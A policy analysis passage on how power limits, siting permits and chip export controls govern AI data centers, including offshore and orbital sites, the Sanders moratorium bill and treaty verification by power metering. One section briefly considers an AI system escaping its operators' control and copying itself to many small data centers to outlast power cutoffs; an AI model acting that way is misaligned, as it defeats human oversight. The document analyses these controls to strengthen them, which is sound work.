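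After the pause, Singapore made companies compete for a fixed amount of data center capacity. In 2023, officials awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants: Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The criteria included energy efficiency and the project's value to Singapore's economy. In 2024, the government said it would make at least 300 more megawatts available over the following years, and it has since opened a second competition for at least 200 megawatts.

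Companies accepted these conditions because Singapore has excellent undersea cables and many customers willing to pay for a nearby site. A country with fewer advantages would find it harder to attach conditions to such small amounts of power.

Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Land and power are cheaper there, and data reaches Singapore in a few thousandths of a second. By industry estimates, Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300, counting sites still planned or under construction. That was nearly as much as Singapore had built over decades.

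The pause can't explain all of this growth. Much of it came after Singapore reopened, when the AI boom was raising demand everywhere and Chinese companies were looking for places abroad to use Nvidia's chips. Johor would probably have grown anyway, but the restrictions gave it a head start and a steady supply of customers who couldn't build in Singapore. Like Kazakhstan, Johor later became more selective. A state committee set up in 2024 to vet data centers rejected about three in ten of its early applications, partly over concerns about water and power.

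Singapore had no authority over what developers built in Johor, but the US government controlled the chips they needed. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export or transfer of American AI chips. The American rule of November 2026 extended license requirements to chips going to Malaysia and Singapore.

The chip rule therefore applied to a load that restrictions on electricity had helped to move. Nobody planned this. Singapore wanted to save power and land, Washington wanted to keep chips from China, and the two measures came seven years apart. By the time the chip rule came, Johor had already installed many of its chips. A government that expected displacement could apply chip controls much earlier, but only if the load moved somewhere that depended on chips that government could restrict.

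### How far AI resembles bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is much more sensitive to the price of power. In mid-2026, a miner earned about $32 a day for each petahash (a thousand trillion guesses) per second. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, that much hashrate draws 20 kilowatts, so

$32 / (0.02 MW × 24 hours) = about $67 per MWh

An AI company breaks even when electricity costs about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, roughly 18 times the break-even price for a Bitcoin miner with typical machines. China's punitive electricity prices could make mining unprofitable by themselves but would hardly affect an AI campus.

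| | Bitcoin mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Highest power price it can bear | About $67 per megawatt-hour | About $1,200 |
| Cost of equipping 20 megawatts | At most about $60 million | $760 million to $940 million |
| Time to set up elsewhere | Weeks to months | Four months at the very fastest, usually a year or more |
| Moving machines abroad | Few restrictions | Often needs a US license |

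The mining cost in the table generously assumes 6,000 rigs at $10,000 each. The AI figures come from campuses that cost between $38 billion and $47 billion per gigawatt, including the buildings. An owner with that much at stake has equally strong reasons to avoid an illegal site that officials might raid and to spend heavily on lawyers, lobbying and private power plants.

AI companies would also find it harder to leave than the miners did. The displaced miners needed little more than a shed and a transformer at their new site, but AI chips need cooling systems and heavy electrical equipment that take much longer to install. Chinese companies made most of the mining rigs and could sell them freely around the world, whereas Nvidia's chips remain subject to American export rules after the first sale, so an owner might need the US government's permission to move them.

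After China banned Bitcoin mining, miners took six months to rebuild the capacity they had lost. AI companies would probably take longer, perhaps one to three years if a ban covered a country with many large data center campuses. Because AI is growing so fast, a delay that long would matter a great deal. The delay would be much shorter for companies that already have spare sites abroad, as the largest do.

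### Splitting AI work across sites

An AI company that couldn't get power for one large campus might try Ben's approach and use many smaller sites. This works well for mining because the rigs don't need to communicate with one another. Serving an AI model to users is nearly as easy to divide. Each request goes to one copy of the model, and a copy can often run on a single rack of 72 chips, which draws about 144 kilowatts at two kilowatts per chip. The company could put one rack in each of a hundred buildings and send each request to whichever rack is free.

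Training is harder to divide among sites because their copies of the model have to stay the same. In the usual method, each site processes its own portion of the data and calculates an adjustment to the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. The sites then average their adjustments and apply the result to every copy before the next step.

A full set of adjustments for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Each site must send up to about twice that amount to average its adjustments with those of the other sites, which takes about 3 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits a second. If each training step takes 30 seconds, the chips lose about a tenth of their time, or less if they can calculate and communicate at the same time. Links this fast require many optical fibers, but they cost little compared with the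 chips.

Researchers have also found ways for sites to communicate less during training. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each site take hundreds of steps alone before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, a link carrying 20 billion bits a second could replace the much faster one in the example. DeepMind first tested the method on small models. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of it across three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, still far smaller than the leading models.

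Large companies already spread training over a few big sites. Google trained its first Gemini models in more than one data center, and in 2025 Microsoft connected new campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could train the same model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, makes this easier. The attempts use a lot of compute but can run at separate sites that need an updated model only occasionally.

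Companies can weaken any rule that applies only above a certain size by splitting a project into smaller sites. New York's pause starts at 50 megawatts, so a company could in principle avoid it by building a gigawatt as 21 sites of 49 megawatts, unless a rule counted sites with the same owner together. Each site would still need a grid connection or a power plant, and local officials could refuse some sites, but the company would no longer depend on any one decision.

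Hiding the sites would be much harder than staying below a permit threshold. To keep every site under 10 megawatts, the size satellites can reliably detect, a one-gigawatt operation would need more than a hundred buildings, each holding up to 5,000 chips worth well over $100 million in total. Ben could buy mining rigs secondhand and plug them in at a friend's factory, but the purchase of 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips would show up in the company's sales records even if nobody found the buildings.

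## Data centers at sea and in orbit

When one country refuses a data center, the developer usually looks for a site on another country's grid. A few companies want to put their chips at sea or in orbit instead, off every grid, where no utility or county board can refuse them. Notebookcheck reports that SpaceX counts the absence of zoning permits among the advantages of its planned satellites. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, Clay Dumas, an investor in the wave-power company Panthalassa, said that permits and grid queues would no longer set the pace of construction and that the only question was "Can we build a bigger factory?"

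### What the companies have built

The floating design closest to an ordinary data center is a barge with its own gas plant. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* describes barges of 75 to 100 megawatts in coastal waters, six of which would form a 450-megawatt campus. A power vessel moored alongside would burn natural gas at first and carry a nuclear reactor later. The Turkish company Karpowership has sold electricity from floating power plants since 2010, but Atomarine still shows its campus only in computer renderings, and its competitors are also at an early stage. *Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* (Uko, 2026) describes a planned 100-megawatt ship that would also desalinate seawater. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) lists other projects, from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts.

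Panthalassa has made more progress with much smaller machines. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) describes a sphere on top of a hollow, mostly underwater tube. Waves drive seawater up the tube into a reservoir, and the water then spins a turbine, as in a hydroelectric dam. The electricity runs AI chips on board, and satellites carry the results to customers.

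Panthalassa's latest prototype of a wave-powered floating data center, Ocean 3, is 170 feet long and generates about 30 kilowatts. In early December it was going through final checks before heading into the Pacific, according to Haberler's *Panthalassa'nın dalga enerjili yüzen veri merkezi Ocean 3 Pasifik'e açılacak* (2026). Panthalassa plans a 200-kilowatt commercial model, Ocean 4, for 2027. The company opened a factory in Washington State in November and has just raised another $250 million, according to Turoczy's *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (2026).

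The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) calls it the first data center chip of its kind in space and reports that Starcloud has since trained a model on its satellite. The company has booked launches for two 8-kilowatt satellites in 2027 and eventually wants 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts.

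SpaceX has a larger plan, called Starmind. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio in the United States, approved up to a million satellites for it. Each would have solar panels about 70 meters across and supply an average of 120 kilowatts to its chips. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

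| Project | Built or tested by December 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomarine gas-powered barges | None announced | No date given | 450-megawatt campuses |
| Panthalassa wave-powered vessels | 30 kilowatts | 200 kilowatts | Factories around the world |
| Starcloud satellites | One chip, under 1 kilowatt | 16 kilowatts | 20 gigawatts |
| SpaceX satellites | None in orbit | Prototypes of about 120 kilowatts | About 120 gigawatts |

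Together, the four projects have built or tested about 31 kilowatts, roughly a millionth of the power capacity of the world's AI data centers. The plans are much larger. Even if SpaceX started today, it would need to launch about 114 satellites a day to have half a million in orbit by November 2038. Existing constellations have about 15,000 satellites in total, according to Techstrong IT.

An AI company whose chips would otherwise sit idle could pay up to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour for power in orbit. A 120-kilowatt satellite would use about 5,300 megawatt-hours in five years, so the company could pay up to $6.3 million for that satellite's power. A launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket costs about $70 million, so at least eleven satellites would have to fit on one rocket to stay within that budget, even before paying for the panels. The much larger Starship might make this possible, but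 SpaceX hasn't shown that yet.

### Which controls survive

| Control | Gas-powered barge | Wave-powered vessel | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Siting permit | Remains near the coast | Weak or absent far from shore | No land permit, but a radio license |
| Fuel deliveries | Remain | Gone | Gone |
| Flag or launch license | Weak, because owners can choose a flag | Weak, because owners can choose a flag | Strong, because few countries and companies can launch |
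| Chip license | Remains for chips sent abroad | Remains for chips sent abroad | Not needed to launch American-owned satellites from the US |
| Network link | Cable or satellite | Satellite | Lasers and ground stations |
| Owner's home jurisdiction | Remains | Remains | Remains |

At sea, the strength of most of these controls depends on distance from shore. Under the law of the sea, a coastal country governs the water out to 12 nautical miles. Out to 200 nautical miles (about 230 ordinary miles), it has the right to regulate energy production from water, currents and wind. Beyond that, authority over a ship mostly belongs to the country whose flag it flies.

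An Atomarine campus in coastal waters would therefore need the local government's permission, and its gas plant would probably need air permits. The Jerusalem Post reports that Panthalassa's vessel needs no permits because it has no anchor or cable. That may be right under today's rules, but the US government could start requiring permits within 230 miles of the coast. Panthalassa's vessels can go farther out because they steer themselves.

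Floating data centers may stay near land. A Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK plans to moor its data centers at port quays. According to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026), the group sees this as a step toward sites farther offshore, where access, telecommunications and independent power are still difficult. A port authority can refuse to let a data center moor there about as easily as a county can refuse to let one be built on land.

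A ship's flag gives a government much less control. Owners can register ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which compete for their business. A registry that asked about AI would probably lose customers to one that didn't. But owners still need a flag, because any country's navy may board a ship without one.

Sun, wind and waves don't have to be delivered, so nobody can stop a wave-powered vessel or a satellite by withholding fuel. A gas-powered campus at sea would depend on tankers, but it could run for longer after a cutoff than most gas plants on land. One large tanker holds enough liquefied gas to run a 450-megawatt campus for seven or eight weeks. A floating reactor could go much longer without refueling, but it would need enriched uranium from one of very few suppliers, a license from a nuclear regulator and permission to enter any port.

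### Launch licenses and radio licenses

A company that moves its chips into orbit no longer needs an electricity supplier, but it does need rockets, which are much harder to find. SpaceX has carried more than four-fifths of the mass the world sent to orbit in recent years. ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network* reports that the startup Starcloud will send its data through SpaceX's Starlink satellites and is counting on SpaceX to launch its full-size spacecraft. Starcloud would have few alternatives if SpaceX refused. Dina reports that Starcloud has set aside part of its new funding for launches it hasn't yet secured.

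The US government also has unusually broad grounds for stopping a launch. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American rockets, can block a payload that would threaten public safety, national security or foreign policy. Utilities and air agencies have much narrower grounds for refusing a data center, so an official who wanted to keep a dangerous AI system from running would have a stronger legal basis for blocking a data center bound for orbit than one on the ground. But the government relies on SpaceX to launch its astronauts and many of its military satellites, so it would be reluctant to use this power against the company.

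The FCC's authority is narrower. National Law Review's *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026) notes that orbital data centers raise questions about how far the agency can regulate space activities beyond radio. SpaceX's satellites will use radio less than most. According to Converge Digest, they will send data to one another mainly by laser and keep radio as a secondary channel for control.

CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the approval's conditions as limits on spectrum, safeguards against interference and the launch deadlines. These conditions protect other satellite operators and do not cover what the chips compute. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) adds that the FCC deferred part of the application, so it could still impose more conditions. But the FCC approved a million satellites within ten months of the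 application, far less time than many data centers wait for a grid connection.

A broader license for orbital data centers might come from the Commerce Department. Mondaq reports that an executive order directed the department to study how to regulate new kinds of space activity. BIS, which administers the chip export controls, is part of the same department, so such a license would be less independent of those controls than a county building permit is.

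### Customers and owners on land

A floating or orbiting data center is limited by how fast it can exchange data with people on land. A satellite link can easily carry a chatbot's answers, which are short pieces of text. Training a large model across many vessels is much harder. At 100 million bits a second, a link to each vessel would take almost two days to send one full set of adjustments for a trillion-parameter model. Laser links between satellites are about a thousand times faster and could send it in under three minutes. A group of satellites could therefore share a training run more easily than a fleet of wave-powered vessels, but the leading runs would need hundreds of machines in either case. A 100-megawatt run would take 500 of Panthalassa's Ocean 4 vessels or more than 800 of SpaceX's satellites.

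The company that provides a vessel's data link could cut it, and a government could order the company to do so. Losing the link would quickly stop the vessel from serving customers, but it might not stop the chips from finishing work they already had, since they would still have power.

Governments also keep their authority over the owners. Atomarine, Panthalassa, Starcloud and SpaceX have their staff, factories and bank accounts on land, mostly in the United States, and an American court could order any of them to switch off its machines. A company could reincorporate abroad, but it would still need customers. Britain used this dependence in the 1960s, when pop stations such as Radio Caroline broadcast from ships outside its territorial waters. In 1967, Parliament made it a crime for British people to supply the ships, work on them or buy advertising. Most of the stations closed. Radio Caroline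 carried on with supplies from the Netherlands until 1968, when a creditor towed its ships away.

A wave-powered vessel with no crew needs fewer supplies than a pirate radio ship. It might also have customers in many countries, some of which might not cooperate with enforcement. Still, few large businesses would risk prosecution to rent compute they could get legally elsewhere.

### Whether chip controls are enough

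A data center's escape from the grid may not matter much if governments still control the chips. The orbital projects support this argument. Starcloud, which has Nvidia as an investor, flew an Nvidia chip, and SpaceX also plans to use Nvidia chips. At two kilowatts per chip, a million SpaceX satellites would need about 60 million chips, ten times Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Musk wants to build a chip factory called the Terafab because otherwise "we don't have the chips", as SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites* quotes him. But a factory for the most advanced chips would still need ASML's machines.

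American export law only partly covers chips in orbit. Launching an item into space does not count as an export, so an American company can put Nvidia's best chips in orbit from Florida without a license from BIS. Transferring the satellite to a Chinese owner would count as an export, but renting out its chips probably would not, because the November 2026 rule on remote access works through export licenses, which the launch does not require. A Chinese company could then use an American satellite much as it can now use a data center in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could close both gaps if it became law.

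Permanently taking chips out of American waters would probably count as an export. But BIS sorts destinations by country, and the open ocean belongs to no country, so a license decision would probably depend on the ship's flag and owner. An Ocean 4 vessel could run about 100 Blackwell chips, a third of the compute that triggers the November rule, so a company's fleet would reach the threshold only if BIS counted all the vessels together.

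Export controls also do little about chips that a company already owns. The company could take them to sea on a barge and might not face another export decision for years, until it needed replacements. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a barge whose crew couldn't repair anything would lose about a quarter of its chips in three years, assuming each fault was permanent. The real loss might be smaller, since restarting a chip often clears the fault. Microsoft also found that servers in a sealed container on the Scottish seabed failed at an eighth of the usual rate.

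A fleet that can't buy new chips would fall behind even if none of its existing chips failed. At the recent rate of growth, the largest AI data center would be about 12 times bigger in three years. Chip controls can therefore keep a runaway fleet from staying at the frontier. They are less useful against a model that is already dangerous and needs only a few thousand old chips to run.

Chinese chips are beyond American licensing whether they run on land, at sea or in space. In May 2025, China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned constellation of 2,800 for AI computing. The 12 together had about as much computing power as two or three H100s. The United States can't stop China from launching more, just as it can't deny grid connections to data centers in China. China also has less reason to leave the grid, because its power is plentiful. American companies that can buy chips but can't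 get grid connections have the most to gain from going offshore, and the United States has authority over them wherever they put their machines.

### What officials would stop seeing

When a data center is at sea, the greatest loss for a regulator may be routine information. A large data center on land creates paperwork even if nobody is looking for dangerous AI, because its developer files plans with the county and asks a utility for power or a state agency for an air permit. Inspectors visit, neighbors complain, and activists take photographs, as they did at Southaven. Hundreds of miles offshore there are no neighbors, and ship surveyors check that a vessel is seaworthy but don't examine what its computers are doing.

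Small vessels would also be hard to find. An Ocean 4 will sit mostly underwater and generate a fiftieth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data center on land. Large ships must broadcast their position, but a crew can turn the transmitter off. The company that provides the satellite link would know roughly where each vessel was, so a regulator could ask the company for its records. A gas-powered barge would be much easier to spot because of its size, its exhaust and the tankers that supply it.

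A fleet large enough to matter would be detectable before it sailed. Five hundred Ocean 4 vessels would require a factory, thousands of tons of steel and about 50,000 advanced chips, all of which an investigator could trace on land. The investigator could use sales records to identify the chips' buyers, but not to locate the chips at sea.

Satellites are easy to find because radar stations and telescopes can track objects much smaller than a 70-meter solar array. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society is worried about the satellites' effect on astronomy, partly because they will be so visible. But knowing where a satellite is doesn't reveal who is using it or for what, and inspectors can't go aboard to count the chips.

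An inspector could do that work at the launch site instead, since every satellite has to pass through one and nobody can add or swap chips after launch. One inspection could therefore establish what hardware a satellite will carry for the rest of its life, which it couldn't do for a building or a ship. The owner could still load new software from the ground, so the inspector would also have to install something that kept reporting how the chips were used.

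## Proposals that combine power limits with chip controls

Limits on electricity fail when a developer can build elsewhere, and chip controls do little about chips a company already owns. Some proposals therefore combine the two, an approach known as layering, so that one may work where the other fails. The most ambitious, a bill in the US Congress, would stop data center construction in the United States and block AI chip exports to most of the world.

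### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

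The bill would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an "artificial intelligence data center", which it defines in two ways. A site qualifies if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 144 kilowatts, so any new AI campus would easily meet the second definition. Neighboring sites under common control count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the 20-megawatt limit by splitting up a campus.

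The bill measures data centers by their electricity use but doesn't ration it. It would stop construction regardless of the power source, so developers couldn't get around it by bringing their own gas turbines, as xAI has done.

The pause would last until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before their release, gave workers a share of the industry's gains, and prevented AI from displacing them. Data centers built afterward could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the affected communities could reject them.

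No Congress can bind a later one, so a future Congress could repeal the pause without meeting any of these conditions. Governor Abbott ended the Texas permit freeze with a letter, but repealing the pause would require a new law, and construction would stay frozen until Congress passed one.

The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's energy and water use, emissions, finances and wages. To check the facts, the Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites, and make future permits depend on compliance. The reports would not have to include the number of chips, the customers or the models trained at a site, which an AI regulator would most want to know. The Secretary could add them, because the list of required contents is only a minimum. The bill sets no fine for building in violation of the moratorium.

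The bill's other half would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, and of equipment containing them, for use in AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. The United States doesn't have these laws yet, so probably no country would qualify on the day the bill took effect. By Epoch AI's count, countries other than the United States and China received about 18 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. The ban would mostly affect these countries, many of which are friendly to the United States.

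### What the two halves do together

A construction freeze alone would send chips to Malaysia or the Gulf, and an export ban alone would send them to American data centers. Together they would leave very few legal uses for a new Nvidia chip. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race. It quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. An American freeze would not meet that condition, but an export ban might come closer, because most countries have no other source of advanced chips.

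The bill would leave some gaps. A Chinese company could still rent chips in existing American data centers, since neither half of the bill covers remote access. The definition covers buildings and other "stationary items" on a site, so it may exclude satellites and moving vessels. Launching a chip into orbit isn't an export, so SpaceX's planned satellites could fall outside both halves. The bill also wouldn't apply to Huawei's chips in Chinese data centers.

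### Prospects in Congress

Most lawmakers in both parties opposed a moratorium when Sanders introduced the bill (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that both versions went to committees and lists no later action as of August. In June, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). A week later, his committee was preparing to vote on data center bills, but a moratorium was not among them (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

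The House passed a much milder bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

The November elections improved the moratorium's chances. Democrats won both chambers. Two weeks later, several current and incoming House members held a press conference to demand a vote (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). One of them, Jim McGovern, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides which bills reach the House floor. He and Pallone would normally become chairs of their committees in January. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium after the election.

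The bill still has little chance of becoming law soon. It expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump, who has pushed for more data centers, could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The coalition behind the bill may also be weaker than it looks. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who distinguishes people who want data centers to pay their way from those prepared to halt their construction. Hawley himself cosponsored another bill that would require data centers to have their own power source, which was meant to protect household electricity bills rather than to stop construction.

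### What the critics say

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, shares Sanders' concern about AI risk but argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the bill is too indirect. It regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to slow AI. She expects construction to move abroad, as it did during Singapore's pause, and thinks the United States would lose the influence it has over data centers on its own soil.

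Purser recognizes that the export ban is meant to prevent this, but objects to its terms, under which a country could have strict AI safety laws and still lose its chip supply because it didn't require union labor. She also warns that long-lasting export controls encourage other countries to develop their own chips. Her alternatives include mandatory testing of leading models by a well-funded government institute, and chip controls without the unrelated conditions.

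Her objection to the conditions is strong, because if the purpose is to make other governments regulate dangerous AI, each extra demand gives them another reason to refuse. Her argument about moving abroad is weaker while the export ban holds. She cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. EPRI expects American AI capacity alone to grow by about 45 gigawatts by 2030. To absorb all of that growth, the region would need American chips and would have to build about 20 times faster than projected.

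Other critics worry that a moratorium would help China. Daly reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the Interior Secretary that it would be a "surrender flag". China's gain would depend on how long the pause lasted. By the earlier estimates, the United States might have about 30 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, roughly ten times the number inside China. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei, China probably couldn't match that total before 2030. A pause of a year or two would leave the United States well ahead in compute, but the bill sets no end date.

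The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a federal moratorium would take decisions about individual plots of land away from local communities. It counted 116 local moratoriums by the end of June, which shows that communities can already refuse. But local refusals can't slow AI nationally as long as other communities approve, so this objection addresses complaints about noise and water much better than concerns about AI itself.

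### Federal land in exchange for safeguards

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, President Biden signed an executive order that used a reward rather than a ban, offering developers leases on federal land for leading AI data centers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites. Agencies would speed up permits and help find places to connect to the grid. Developers had to arrange and pay for their own electricity, which had to come from new clean sources and match their use hour by hour.

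In return, the departments were to write safety and security terms into the leases:

- Operators would protect their buildings, computers and model weights (a trained model's parameters) to government standards.
- They would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to work together on testing models developed or run at the site.
- They would report their investors, and limit the role of any that the government considered a security risk.
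- They would buy a suitable share of American-made chips, or plan how to start using them.

The order linked power and chips through a contract. A company that wanted federal land had to accept conditions on both, and on its models. Developers had good reason to consider the offer. If a federal site saved the one-gigawatt model campus three months of waiting with its chips in place, the time saved would be worth almost $2 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of security and testing. But the order could not bind a company that found a fast site elsewhere, and Mississippi required much less of xAI.

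President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, a little over six months after Biden signed it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized the order's diversity and climate requirements. The revocation also removed its model testing and security terms. Trump's replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land but doesn't require developers to let the government test their models.

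The land program continued in July 2026, when the NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department that manages nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The plan is for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own generation, using gas at first and nuclear power later. The same month, Tamborrino (2026) reported in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* that another campus would be built at a former uranium enrichment site. As landlord at these sites, the government could still ask for model testing in any lease it hasn't signed, but it will have much less bargaining power once it has signed a lease without such terms.

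### Grid access in exchange for disclosure

Some people in AI safety would apply a similar bargain to the public grid. A developer asking for a very large connection would have to say who owns the site, who its main customers are, and whether it will be used to train or run leading models. Developers that complied could get faster connections or permission to expand, while those that refused would wait longer or get service that the utility could interrupt.

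Utilities aren't qualified to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, so under this proposal an AI or cybersecurity agency could check the developer's answers and tell the utility whether to connect the site. American utilities already wait for a building inspector's approval before they switch on the power to a new house. Requiring developers to disclose information also has a precedent in Québec, where a special tariff for bitcoin miners makes customers declare what their computers are for.

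The proposal also includes emergency curtailment. Operators would classify their work in advance by how safely it could be stopped. Training can usually be paused, but a hospital may depend on a model that answers questions in real time. Officials would then know what they were switching off in an emergency. They would also need authority over backup and on-site power.

Supporters think such a switch might help if an AI system escaped its operators' control. It might defeat software safeguards, but it would still need people to fuel the generators and restart equipment by hand. That dependence might delay the system and give people more time to notice. The argument is strongest for systems that need a large site. A model that could copy itself to many small data centers would be little affected if one of them lost power.

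This design would disrupt ordinary construction less than the others discussed here, and a state could start with the disclosure alone, much as Texas started with its audit. The proposal's main weakness is that a developer can avoid the questions by going off the grid, unless the state also asks them of developers with off-grid sites.

### Checking a treaty with an electricity meter

An international agreement to limit AI would need a way to check whether countries were complying. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor power consumption. One of the strictest drafts came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, in 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require countries to put any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility.

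Power records could help inspectors check how many chips a declared site has. Suppose a country declares 10,000 chips at one data center. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they should draw between 14 and 20 megawatts at full load. If the meter shows 26 megawatts, at least 6 megawatts have no declared use, and the site may hold 3,000 or more undeclared chips. Inspectors would then have grounds to count the chips in person.

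A normal reading is less informative, because chips don't always run at full power. At two kilowatts each and Epoch AI's figure of 71 percent for average load, 10,000 chips would use about 14 megawatts, leaving room for almost 3,000 hidden chips to run at full power without pushing the total above 20 megawatts. To detect them, inspectors would need to compare the meter reading with records of how hard the declared chips were working at the same moment. They could also narrow the range of expected power use by measuring how much power the chips take to run a known task.

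Even if inspectors could estimate how much power a site should use to within 5 percent, the operator of a one-gigawatt campus could still hide 50 megawatts, enough for at least 25,000 chips.

The records also have to be accurate. In China, the state owns the main utilities, so a government that wanted to cheat could alter the bills. A site might also have a gas plant or solar panels that never appear on a utility's meter. Inspectors would therefore want their own sensors on the cables that feed the racks. They could also measure the heat removed by the cooling system, which has to warm about 480 liters of water by 10 degrees Celsius every second to carry away 20 megawatts. Falsifying the bills, the cable readings and the cooling measurements together would be much harder than falsifying any one of them.

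Power meters would be most useful for confirming a shutdown. If the parties agreed to switch off their chips, a reading near zero would be strong evidence that the chips at that site weren't running. It wouldn't show that the chips were still there, so inspectors would also have to seal or count them.

Power records are much worse at finding secret sites. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw at least 10 megawatts, which is more than 400 times the roughly 23 kilowatts that sixteen H100s draw with cooling. A hidden site just below that limit could hold about 7,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could exceed the draft treaty's limit on training in about four days. A treaty this strict would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory, and could use power records to check the sites that countries declare.

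### Why a limit in megawatts loosens

The table uses the same conversion from power to chips to show how much computing other rules would allow. It assumes 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, except where a rule counts H100s directly.

| Power | Where this level matters | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 23 kilowatts | Monitoring under the draft treaty | 16 H100s |
| 50 kilowatts | Québec's bitcoin tariff | 25–36 |
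| 500 kilowatts | EU energy reports from data centers | 250–360 |
| 1 megawatt | US rule on remote access, November 2026 | About 760 H100s |
| 10 megawatts | Reliable satellite detection | 5,000–7,000 |
| 20 megawatts | Sanders bill's equipment test | 10,000–14,000 |
| 50 megawatts | New York's permit freeze | 25,000–36,000 |
| 100 megawatts | Trump's order on faster permits | 50,000–71,000 |

Twenty megawatts would power about 10,000 Blackwell chips, which could match the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in less than a month. The Sanders bill could still cover a smaller site under its test of use "at scale", but officials would have to learn what the site was doing to apply that test.

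If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, the computing possible under a fixed limit grows over five years by a factor of

1.4⁵ = about 5.4

EPRI's range of efficiency gains would give a factor of four to eight. Better algorithms loosen the limit further. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that trend also continued, a site under the same power limit could do work that today would need a site about a thousand times larger.

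A regulator could lower the limit each year to offset gains in computing per watt. If those gains were 40 percent a year, a 20-megawatt limit would have to fall by 29 percent a year to hold computing constant. It would reach about 10 megawatts after two years, where satellites start to miss data centers, and less than 4 megawatts after five years. Lowering the limit at this rate still wouldn't account for better algorithms.

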